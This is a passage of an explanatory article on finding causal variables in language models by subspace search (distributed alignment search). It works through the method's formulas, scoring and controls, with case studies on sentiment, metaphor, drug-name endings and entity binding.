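# Causal variables found by subspace search in pretrained language models

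## How a variable is located in a subspace

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. To do this well, it has to carry information forward from earlier words, such as whether the subject of the sentence was singular or plural. Interpretability research studies where inside the network such information sits and what form it takes. In one method, subspace search, researchers name a quantity that the model might be tracking, called a *causal variable*. They then look for a few directions in the model's internal state, which span a *subspace* of that state. Copying the state along those directions from one input to another should change the output just as a change in the variable would.

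*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard form of the method, distributed alignment search (DAS), and tested it on a small purpose-built network and a model with extra training for one task. Pretrained models are harder targets. They have learned to predict words from large amounts of ordinary text, and nobody built them around the variable in question. The first large case was Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied on a price-tagging task.

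### The state, and a pair of inputs

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. Its length is fixed for a given model, at 128 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 in Alpaca.

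The residual stream is also a bottleneck, as *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) points out. Any information from the input that affects the output must be in the stream, at some token position, after every layer, or it could not reach the next one. So a researcher knows to search the stream, but still has to choose the layer, the token position and the directions.

The search also needs inputs that differ in the variable and in nothing else. Two such inputs form a *minimal pair*. Arora and colleagues use pairs like this one:

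- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

"Senators" is plural in both sentences, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the singular sentence wrong. The experimenter runs the model on the *base* input, with part of its internal state taken from a run on the *source* input. Below, the singular sentence is the base and the plural one is the source.

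### Why reading a property out of the state is not enough

The older way to look for a property is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the state. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers. If it can tell singular subjects from plural ones in sentences it was not trained on, grammatical number is *decodable*, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives several reasons. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information the probe reads. And a probe with enough parameters can fit noise.

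In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words, uses the properties that linear probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Deleting coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Deleting 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7 per cent, so BERT does use part of speech to predict words.

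The results for phrase boundaries were different. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Yet when the target word was visible in the input, word prediction accuracy went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent after the deletion. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, the deletion lowered accuracy by a little under one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation, over their six properties, between how well a probe reads a property and how much BERT's word prediction depends on it, but six properties are too few for this to be strong evidence that the two are unrelated.

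The gap between decodability and causal use also appears in settings where the right answer is fully known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking only the attention link that carries information from an opening bracket to its closing partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help to compute where attention goes, so the deletion test alone understated their role.

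Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe that reads from the state of a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few active directions ("features") drawn from many candidates. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe had found some features that matter to the answer, but most of its top features were not among the most influential. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features on the probe's list alone flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent.

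In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct candidate answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials where the language model had output the wrong one.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could clearly decode the count from the same tokens, but they had no influence. A linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum can recover, so its failure may mean only that the information has some other form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

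To learn about use, then, an experimenter has to change the state and watch the output.

### The hypothesis and the swap

A subspace search starts from a hypothesis, in the form of a small algorithm with a named variable. For the verb example two lines will do:

1. Set PLURAL to true if the subject is plural, and to false if it is singular.
2. Output "are" if PLURAL is true, and "is" if it is false.

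Published hypotheses can be just as simple. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models learn sentences where a fronted word such as "who" leaves a gap later on. Its hypothesis has one variable, FILLER_PRESENT, with the values 0 and 1.

Because the algorithm is explicit, we can work out what it outputs when we change a variable. If we run it on the base sentence but overwrite PLURAL with its value from the source sentence, it outputs "are". If the model implements this algorithm, some part of its state must play the role of PLURAL, and overwriting that part with its value from the source sentence should make the model output "are" too. Replacing part of the model's state on the base input with the same part from the source input, then letting the model finish, is called an *interchange intervention*.

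The crudest version copies the whole vector at one token position. That carries over everything in which the two states differ, so a success shows only that the position matters at that layer. The finer version copies the state along a few directions and leaves the rest alone:

new state = b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb)

Here b and s are the states on the base and source inputs, both vectors of length n. R is an n × k matrix whose columns are directions in the state space. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. The number of columns, k, is the *dimension* or *rank* of the subspace. Rᵀs and Rᵀb are the coordinates of the two states along those directions, k numbers each. The formula converts the difference between these coordinates back into a vector of length n and adds it to the base state.

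The swap is exact because the columns of R are orthonormal. Multiplying the new state by Rᵀ gives Rᵀb + (Rᵀs − Rᵀb) = Rᵀs, so the new state matches the source inside the subspace. The added term has no component orthogonal to the columns, so the new state matches the base in every orthogonal direction. If a column had length two, the change along it would be four times as large as it should be. Orthonormality also means that the formula depends only on the subspace as a whole. Rotating the columns within the subspace changes R but not the new state, so the search identifies a plane, for example, but not particular axes in it.

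In a two-dimensional example, the base state is (2, 1), the source state is (−3, −1), and the single column of R is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

- The base projects to 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.
- The source projects to −3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −2.6.
- The difference is −4.6, and −4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.76, −3.68).
- The new state is (2 − 2.76, 1 − 3.68) = (−0.76, −2.68).

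The new state's component along (0.6, 0.8) is −2.6, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is −0.608 + 1.608 = 1.0, which matches the base's 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. A full swap would have changed that component too, to the source's −1.8. We have to run the remaining layers to find out whether they turn (−0.76, −2.68) into "are". This mixed state may not be one that any real sentence produces, which is one reason to treat these experiments with some care.

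Swapping individual neurons, the separate numbers in the vector, can miss a variable that is stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues show this with a toy network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is above zero. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is False. If the first neuron stored the first input, replacing its value with the one it has on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should change the output to True. But the sum is then 1.54 and the result −0.26, so the output is still False. The network stores the first input separately from the second, but across both neurons, along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along that direction gives exactly the hidden state for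 (1, 1), so the result is 0.08 and the output is True.

### How the search learns its directions

In the toy network, one can read the angle off the weights. In a real model the angle is unknown, so DAS finds R by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps used to train neural networks.

1. The experimenter runs the model on the source and stores the state at the chosen layer and token.
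2. The model runs on the base up to the same place, where the formula above replaces the state, using the current R.
3. The remaining layers finish the computation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer that the algorithm predicts, here "are".
4. The optimiser works out how each entry of R affects that loss and adjusts R to lower it, keeping the columns orthonormal.

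R starts out random, and training changes only R. The model's weights and the hypothesised algorithm stay frozen, so the model learns no new skill. Training can use little data and few steps. For example, Arora and colleagues search for a single direction (k = 1) at each site using 400 training pairs and 100 steps, then evaluate it on 100 other pairs.

Some choices remain outside the gradient descent. The experimenter fixes the layer and the token position, and normally repeats the search over many of them. The dimension k needs fixing too, and trying every value is out of the question: a state with 1,024 dimensions would need 1,024 searches per site. Wu and colleagues therefore developed *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size along with the directions. It rotates the whole state and gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of its value comes from the source. The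 weight depends on a learned boundary. For a variable whose upper boundary is b, dimension i gets a weight of about sigmoid((b − i)/β), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a "temperature" that sets how soft the edge is. (A matching factor handles the lower boundary.)

With b = 10 and β = 2, dimension 8 takes 73 per cent of its value from the source and dimension 12 takes 27 per cent. This gradual change in weights lets gradient descent move the boundary. During training β shrinks towards zero, and at 0.1 the same two dimensions have weights of almost 1 and 0. For evaluation, every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1, so the intervention swaps a fixed number of dimensions.

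### Scoring an intervention

**Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)** is the share of interventions after which the model gives the output the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Many test sets also include pairs in which the variable has the same value in the base and source inputs. The algorithm predicts no change for these pairs, so a swap that changes the answer counts as a failure.

IIA has to be compared with a baseline, because an intervention that does nothing scores 0.50 if half the trials call for no change. Wu and colleagues measured the baseline by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. It was about 0.50 for some of their hypotheses and 0.60 for others, depending on how often the answer was supposed to change. The model's accuracy on the task also roughly limits IIA, since a model that often fails the task will often miss the predicted output even if the subspace is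 right.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the model implements the hypothesis faithfully. Geiger and colleagues' own results show why that needs a qualification. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, and found subspaces for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside the "left pair" subspace for a part that held the identity of the first object, and got 0.51, which is chance. The network had kept the relation and dropped the objects. A BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another also reached 1.00, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that subspace split almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, into one part for each word's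 identity. What looked like a stored relation was two stored words. (These figures are the best of three runs, on the training data.)

A failed search is less informative than a successful one, because the variable may have a form that no linear subspace captures, or the model may follow an algorithm that nobody tested.

**The log odds-ratio** records how far the answer moved, where IIA records only whether it arrived. Write p for the model's probabilities on the base input before the intervention and p* for those after it:

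log odds-ratio = ln [ p(base answer) / p(source answer) × p*(source answer) / p*(base answer) ]

Suppose that on "The author near the senators" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, and that after the swap it gives "is" 0.2 and "are" 0.6. The odds change from 8 to 1 in favour of "is" to 3 to 1 in favour of "are". The score is the natural log of the product of these odds, ln 24, or about 3.2. A score of zero means the swap had no effect, and a negative score means it strengthened the original answer. If the probabilities had moved only to 0.5 and 0.4, the score would still be ln 6.4, about 1.9, but IIA would count a failure because "is" would remain the likelier word.

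Arora and colleagues compute a method's score for a whole model by taking the best token position in each layer and averaging over the layers. A method therefore scores well if it finds one strong position in every layer. The score does not measure how many positions matter.

A **control task** guards against a search that is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random part-of-speech label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. On real parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and a larger, non-linear one 97.3. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent and the larger one 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5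 for the larger one, whose high score owed a good deal to its capacity to memorise.

The same suspicion applies to DAS, because it trains directly on the model's output and because such searches can have some success even on untrained networks. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the control to DAS. They keep the two classes of sentence but replace the answers with arbitrary words, so the search must make the model output "dog" instead of "is" and "give" instead of "are". Pretraining would not teach a model this mapping. Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control. For example, a direction that scores 3.2 on the real task and 1.2 on the control (invented numbers) has a selectivity of 2.0.

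Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes destroy the linguistic property, whereas this control keeps the distinction between singular and plural sentences and makes only its link to the output arbitrary. The variable may therefore still be present in the state when the control score is high. But a high score shows that the search can find directions that produce whatever outputs it is trained to produce, which makes its success on the real task less informative.

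### Other ways to choose a direction

Any vector, scaled to length one, can serve as a one-column R in the swap formula, so other methods of finding a direction can be compared with DAS using the same formula. The usual alternatives are listed below.

| Method | What it uses | The direction it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | States and their labels | Average state of one class minus average state of the other |
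| Linear probe | States and their labels | The weights of a classifier that separates the classes |
| Principal components | States only | The line along which the states vary most |
| k-means | States only | The line joining the centres of two clusters that the method finds for itself |
| DAS | States, and the model's output after the swap | The direction whose swap best produces the predicted answer |

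Only DAS learns from the model's behavior after the intervention. The other four methods use only the distribution of the states, so a separate test must show whether later layers respond to a swap along the directions they find. The difference of means, for example, captures every difference between the average singular and plural states, including parts that no later layer uses. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the sentences in each pair differ in little else. Principal components are even more prone to it. If the sentences vary most in topic, the first component will follow topic, and swapping along it will have little effect on the verb.

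A strong result for a baseline is good evidence because the method cannot tune its direction to the output. A weak result is harder to interpret, since the method may just have chosen a poor direction.

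## Sentiment and other yes-or-no properties of a text

All five of these methods have been tried on sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023; published version 2024) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are now far from the frontier, so the numerical results are dated. The design is still worth studying because the directions came from one template sentence and the tests extended to real film reviews.

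### One template, five directions

The template was "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Tigges and colleagues used 55 of their 85 adjectives for fitting and kept the other 30, and all the verbs, for testing.

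At each layer, they used each of the five methods to derive a direction from the residual stream at the adjective, with DAS limited to one dimension. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the probe and the difference of means gave almost the same direction (0.99). The DAS direction had a similarity of 0.87 to both, 0.80 to the principal component and 0.73 to the k-means direction. No method's direction had a similarity above 0.03 to a random direction.

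Tigges and colleagues interpret this as five noisy estimates of a single direction. That seems fair, though "single" slightly overstates how well the estimates agree. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.73 are 43 degrees apart, and only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other.

Two checks suggest that the direction tracks more than the words used to fit it. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from ordinary web text onto each direction, kept the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end, and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4's labels, which received only a cursory human check, agreed with the direction for 78 per cent (k-means) to 89 per cent (the probe) of tokens. The team also collected 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it". In 96 per cent of these, the state at the negated word switched sides along the DAS direction between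 the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, which would not happen if the direction only recorded whether each word was good or bad.

### Swapping sentiment in Pythia-1.4B

Both checks read the state without changing it. For the causal test, Tigges and colleagues swapped the state along each direction and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. They used template prompts with unseen adjectives, and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase. They dropped the 17 per cent of Treebank phrases that Pythia-1.4B misclassified and matched the rest by length into 460 pairs. Each phrase's prompt ended in "Review Sentiment:", and the answer was "Positive" or "Negative".

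| Direction or subspace | Template prompts flipped | Treebank pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from the layer that worked best for that method, so all the rows are somewhat inflated. Still, a direction that DAS learned from a few dozen adjectives reversed the answer on more than half of the real phrases when swapped in a single layer. The other four methods reversed it in fewer than one case in five. They come closer to DAS on a graded score, the average change in the gap between the two answers. On the Treebank pairs that change was 47.0 per cent for DAS, 30.8 for the probe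 and 27.5 for the difference of means. So the other methods' directions often narrowed the gap considerably without reversing the answer.

Overfitting is the likeliest explanation for the fall from 53.5 to 39.4 per cent as DAS gains dimensions. A two-dimensional subspace can always contain the best single direction, so a larger subspace should do at least as well on the prompts used for fitting. Tigges and colleagues report that extra dimensions improve the score on those prompts but not on different text. The added directions probably help with the adjectives and template used for fitting, but on a real review they copy across material unrelated to sentiment.

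Sentiment may take up more than one dimension. Finding a single direction that works shows that one is enough for the cases tested, but it does not rule out others. A search trained on a few dozen adjectives in one sentence frame could hardly pick up irony or faint praise, and 46.5 per cent of the Treebank pairs did not flip. Tigges and colleagues say they may have found only the main component of several more specific directions. They also cannot tell whether the model has one axis running from bad to good or separate directions for "positive" and "negative". They found another direction that marks emotionally loaded words of either kind. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction and subtracting gives a "negative" one, so the two descriptions cover the same plane.

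The directions transferred best from template to Treebank near the middle of the model, which suggests that they reflect more than the dictionary meaning of single words. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), a probing study of Meta's LLaMA models, also found sentiment most concentrated in the middle layers. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that sentiment vectors transfer well between settings, but that the assumption of a straight line holds only approximately.

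### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues found that the models represent sentiment at the words that express it, which are the obvious token positions to search, and also gather it at neutral words and punctuation marks. They named this gathering at neutral tokens the *summarization motif*.

They first saw this in GPT-2 small on the film template, where they traced the answer to nine attention heads, the components that move information from one token position to another. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from the original words. Swapping the circuit's activity at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3 per cent of answers, while swapping all of its activity there flipped 97 per cent. That direction therefore accounts for much of the circuit's effect at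 those words, but not all of it.

The motif is clearer in a harder task, which uses short stories where one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with, for example, "Jack feels very", and the model must complete it with "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this. Its important heads attended mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties" and copied information from there to the second "Jack" and to "feels". The model then used the information at those two tokens to produce its answer.

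To measure how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention patterns, so that the model could not simply look elsewhere, and swapped in values from a story with the preferences reversed:

- Swapping the phrases and their commas cut the gap between the right and wrong answers by 75 per cent.
- Swapping only the words before the commas cut it by 38 per cent.
- Swapping only the commas cut it by 37 per cent.

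So the commas accounted for as much of the effect as the words they followed. In a version where full stops ended the phrases, a full stop's effect relative to that of its phrase grew as more irrelevant text separated the preferences from the rest of the story. The ratio was 0.29 with no text in between, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

In their main test, Tigges and colleagues used real reviews from the Treebank that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Deleting the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the deletion removed 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent. Deleting the direction only at commas removed 18 points, which is 36 per cent of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the full effect. Deleting random directions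 changed the results by less than 1 per cent.

The "nearly half" depends on the measure. Deleting the direction everywhere shrank the gap between the two answers by 71 per cent, while deleting it only at commas shrank the gap by 18 per cent, a quarter as much. Either share is large for a punctuation mark, especially since nobody had deliberately placed the commas at the ends of opinionated phrases. Tigges and colleagues also replaced the entire state at each comma with the average comma state. This lowered accuracy by 19 points, hardly more than the 18 points lost by deleting one direction, so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contribute to this task.

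### What one shared direction leaves out

A complaint to a friend and a complaint to a head office can be equally negative but sound very different. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether such differences in usage change how a model represents sentiment itself. The study used instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with seven or eight billion parameters.

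Du and colleagues had GPT-4o write 221 event outlines, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and turn each into a positive and a negative text in eight styles, for a total of 3,536 texts. Four of the styles were tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and four were audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers). For each event and style, they subtracted the model's state on the negative text from its state on the positive one. They then averaged these differences over the training events and scaled the result to length one to get the shared sentiment direction.

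On events held out of training, the average difference for the tones or the audiences lined up closely with this direction, with a median cosine between 0.953 and 0.975 depending on the model and the method of summarising the state. But for a single pair of texts, the direction captured only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. Removing it left between 0.833 and 0.909 of the length.

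These numbers are consistent. Averaging over many events cancels what is peculiar to each one, so the averages agree even when the individual differences point in many different directions. Squared lengths add, so removing 30 per cent of the squared length leaves 70 per cent, and the remaining length is √0.70, or about 0.84, of the original.

A large remainder is unsurprising, because positive and negative texts use different words. Du and colleagues tested whether the remainders vary systematically with style. They averaged the remainders for each tone or audience, then tried to identify the style of an unseen remainder by its nearest average. They repeated this with shuffled labels and took the 95th percentile of those scores as a threshold. The real labels scored 11 to 36 percentage points above this threshold for tone and 5 to 33 points above it for audience. Four averages can differ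 in at most three dimensions, and two of these captured at least 90 per cent of the variation between them.

Deleting the three-dimensional subspace for tone or audience left 46 to 64 per cent of the measured usage information on the test events. Deleting three random dimensions left all of it, and deleting a subspace fitted to shuffled labels left 97 to 99 per cent. However, Du and colleagues deleted these dimensions from stored differences, not from a running model. The result shows where the information is, but by the standard of the previous section it still concerns decodability.

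One experiment intervened on Llama while it was writing. It added a tone direction at layer 20, after removing any component along the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o, judging blind, compared the steered sentences with sentences written with no intervention, with a random direction, and with a wrong or opposite tone. It chose the steered sentence as the better match for the target tone in 92.8 per cent of 608 comparisons. The steered sentence kept the requested sentiment in 150 of 152 cases. This is good evidence that Llama has a usable tone direction separate from sentiment. It is weaker evidence for the main claim, because the tone direction averages over positive and negative texts. Intervening on the part of sentiment that varies with tone would require the remainders themselves.

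These findings are compatible with the Treebank result. Tigges and colleagues measured how far one direction controls a choice between "Positive" and "Negative", and Du and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two states it accounts for. One direction can have a good deal of control over the choice while accounting for little of the difference.

### Metaphorical and literal use

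In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) used DAS to search seven models for the distinction between literal phrases, such as "warm coffee", and metaphorical ones, such as "warm welcome". The prompt gave four labelled examples, then a sentence such as "The welcome is warm", and the model had to continue "This sentence is:" with "metaphoric" or "literal".

To choose a position, Li and colleagues first swapped whole vectors, one token and layer at a time. As expected, the word that differed between the sentences and the last token of the prompt both mattered. The full stop at the end of the sentence also mattered, much as commas did in the sentiment work. They ran the subspace search at the full stop, in the layer where swapping the whole vector had the most effect, with subspaces of 16 and 32 dimensions. The table gives the better setting for each model. Its last column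 shows the results of steering free text with the same subspace, discussed below.

| Model | Layer | Dimensions | IIA | Literal explanations turned metaphorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52 | 32 | 0.843 | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 | 16 | 0.830 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19 | 16 | 0.807 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 16 | 0.793 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 32 | 0.711 | 19% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 11 | 16 | 0.691 | 16% |
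| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 32 | 0.640 | 28% |

Every test example required a flip, so an intervention that did nothing would score close to zero, not 0.50. The scores are respectable, but they leave between a sixth and a third of the cases unexplained. They also do not rise with model size, as the larger Llama has the lowest score.

Li and colleagues tested whether metaphor has one subspace or a separate one for each kind. The adjectives fall into eight domains, including temperature, taste, light and strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, subspaces trained on one domain scored between 0.309 and 0.645 on new examples from that domain. A subspace trained on all eight scored higher in every domain, from 0.500 for clarity to 0.967 for strength. They take this as a sign of a general concept. The joint subspace also had far more training data, so they repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 9B with equal amounts,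 and it still did as well or better in six of the eight domains.

Another worry is that the subspace may hold the label the prompt asks for rather than metaphor itself. To test the subspace on free text, Li and colleagues had the models explain what the adjective meant in a sentence, and steered every generated token towards the average metaphorical state within the subspace. Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery" before steering and "extremely cold and unfriendly" after it. But such changes were uncommon in all seven models, as the last column shows. Steering from metaphorical to literal worked in 9 to 19 per cent of cases. Another model judged the explanations, and agreed with a human annotator on 79 per cent of a sample from Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that the subspace may be partly specific to the classification task, which seems right.

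### Endings of drug names

Many drug names have an ending that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to nonsense stems to invent drug names such as "dimicillin". They asked models what each drug was and gave them four options: the definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug". For names with real endings, the models often chose the matching definition.

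Mo and colleagues ran the subspace search on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a fully open model with 32 layers, using DAS with a one-dimensional subspace at each layer. Both names in a pair have the same real ending and differ only in the nonsense stem, but the model clearly favours the definition for one and "non-existent drug" for the other. Since the drug class is the same for both names, the variable is whether the model answers from the ending or rejects the name. They swapped the state at the last token of the name and trained the direction to reproduce the source's probabilities over all four options.

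The effect rose sharply from layer 2, peaked at layers 7 to 10 and collapsed after layer 17. At the peak, the swap removed about 85 per cent of the divergence between the model's probabilities and the source's, but it changed the top answer to the source's in only 45 per cent of cases. Swapping whole vectors also showed that the ending's influence at that token was in the early and middle layers.

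Mo and colleagues then steered along the layer 8 direction on 150 new examples. Strong steering made the model answer "non-existent" for 84 per cent of the names it had confidently matched to a definition, and accept the definition for 76 per cent of the names it had confidently rejected. Steering along a random direction, or along one from layer 23, where the search had failed, had almost no effect. These percentages are higher than the 45 per cent because steering can push the state further than any real source input would, so they measure how controllable the answer is rather than how the model normally arrives at it.

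The success rates of the drug-name and metaphor searches are not comparable. Mo and colleagues allowed a single dimension, while Li and colleagues tried 16 and 32, which leaves open whether fewer would work for metaphor. Training the direction also helped more for drug names than for metaphor. For drug names, the learned direction flipped 76 per cent of answers at layer 8, while the average difference between the two groups of states, applied at the same strength, flipped 30 per cent. For metaphor, the average difference corrected the models' wrong classifications more often than the DAS subspace in three of the seven models, and made literal explanations metaphorical more often in six.

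## Which attribute belongs to which entity

Sentiment and metaphor are properties that a text or phrase either has or lacks, but a model also has to represent relations between the things in a text. For example, after "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", a model can reliably complete "Box Z contains the" only if it has kept track of which item is in which box. Storing the items and boxes alone is not enough, because they would be the same if the coffee and the stone swapped places. Researchers call keeping track of these pairs *binding*, and they call the boxes *entities* and their contents *attributes*.

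The pairing has to be in the model's internal state because the model could not have learned from its training text what is in Box Z here. Training can store lasting facts in the weights, such as the country a city is in.

It is less clear which variable to search for. Suppose an experimenter copies part of the model's state from a source text and the answer changes from "coffee" to "stone". The copied part may have held "the second box", "Box M" or the word "stone" itself. To tell which, the experimenter needs inputs on which these three possibilities would lead to different answers.

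### A tag on each pair

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*. The states at "coffee" and "Z" would both carry tag 0, and the states at "stone" and "M" would carry tag 1. When asked about Box Z, the model would look for the attribute whose tag matches Z's. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30b, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model had to name the city where one of them lives.

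Feng and Steinhardt first replaced whole states. When they replaced the state at an attribute with one from another text, the model output the new attribute. When they replaced the states of an entity and its attribute together, the model output the new attribute for a question about the new entity, and gave every candidate roughly equal probability for a question about the old one. They then changed where states appeared to be. These models add position information inside each layer's attention step, so an experimenter can change a state's apparent position in the text without altering the state itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two entities hardly changed the answers. Moving the attributes had a small, gradual effect, which Feng and Steinhardt explained as a general preference for later attributes.

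Next they asked what form the tag takes. Their hypothesis was that the model simply adds it to the content:

state at attribute a with tag k = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) is a vector for the attribute and b(k) is a vector for the tag. Nobody can observe b(k) alone, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the state at the first attribute from the state at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancelled the f(a) vectors and left b(1) − b(0). They added this difference to the first attribute and subtracted it from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the attributes exchange tags and the model gives each person the other's city.

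As predicted, exchanging the attributes' tags lowered the model's accuracy, scored against the original text, from 0.99 and 1.00 on the two questions to 0.00 and 0.03. Exchanging the entities' tags instead lowered it to 0.00 and 0.01. Exchanging both should cancel out, and it brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

These vectors are computed by averaging, without training on the model's output, so their success is strong evidence by the standard for baselines in the first section. However, it does not establish the dimension of a subspace. Feng and Steinhardt changed the state at every layer at once, using a separate direction for each layer, and they treated the token after each entity as part of the entity.

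Using the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether other vectors could serve as tags. Texts with three pairs gave them two difference vectors, which span a plane. In a text with two pairs, they first removed the difference between the tags, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added one point of the plane to the first pair and another point to the second. When the two points lay close together, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. When they lay far apart, accuracy recovered, even for combinations with negative coefficients and for points outside the triangle formed by the three original tags. Binding therefore depends on the members of a pair having matching tags and the pairs having different ones, not on the particular tags the model produces. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that tags occupy a continuous subspace. They chose to test two dimensions, and the full subspace may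 well be larger.

The tags also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in three-pair texts about capitals, then added difference vectors taken from other kinds of text. With three pairs, chance accuracy is 0.33.

| Where the added vectors came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All the people listed first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
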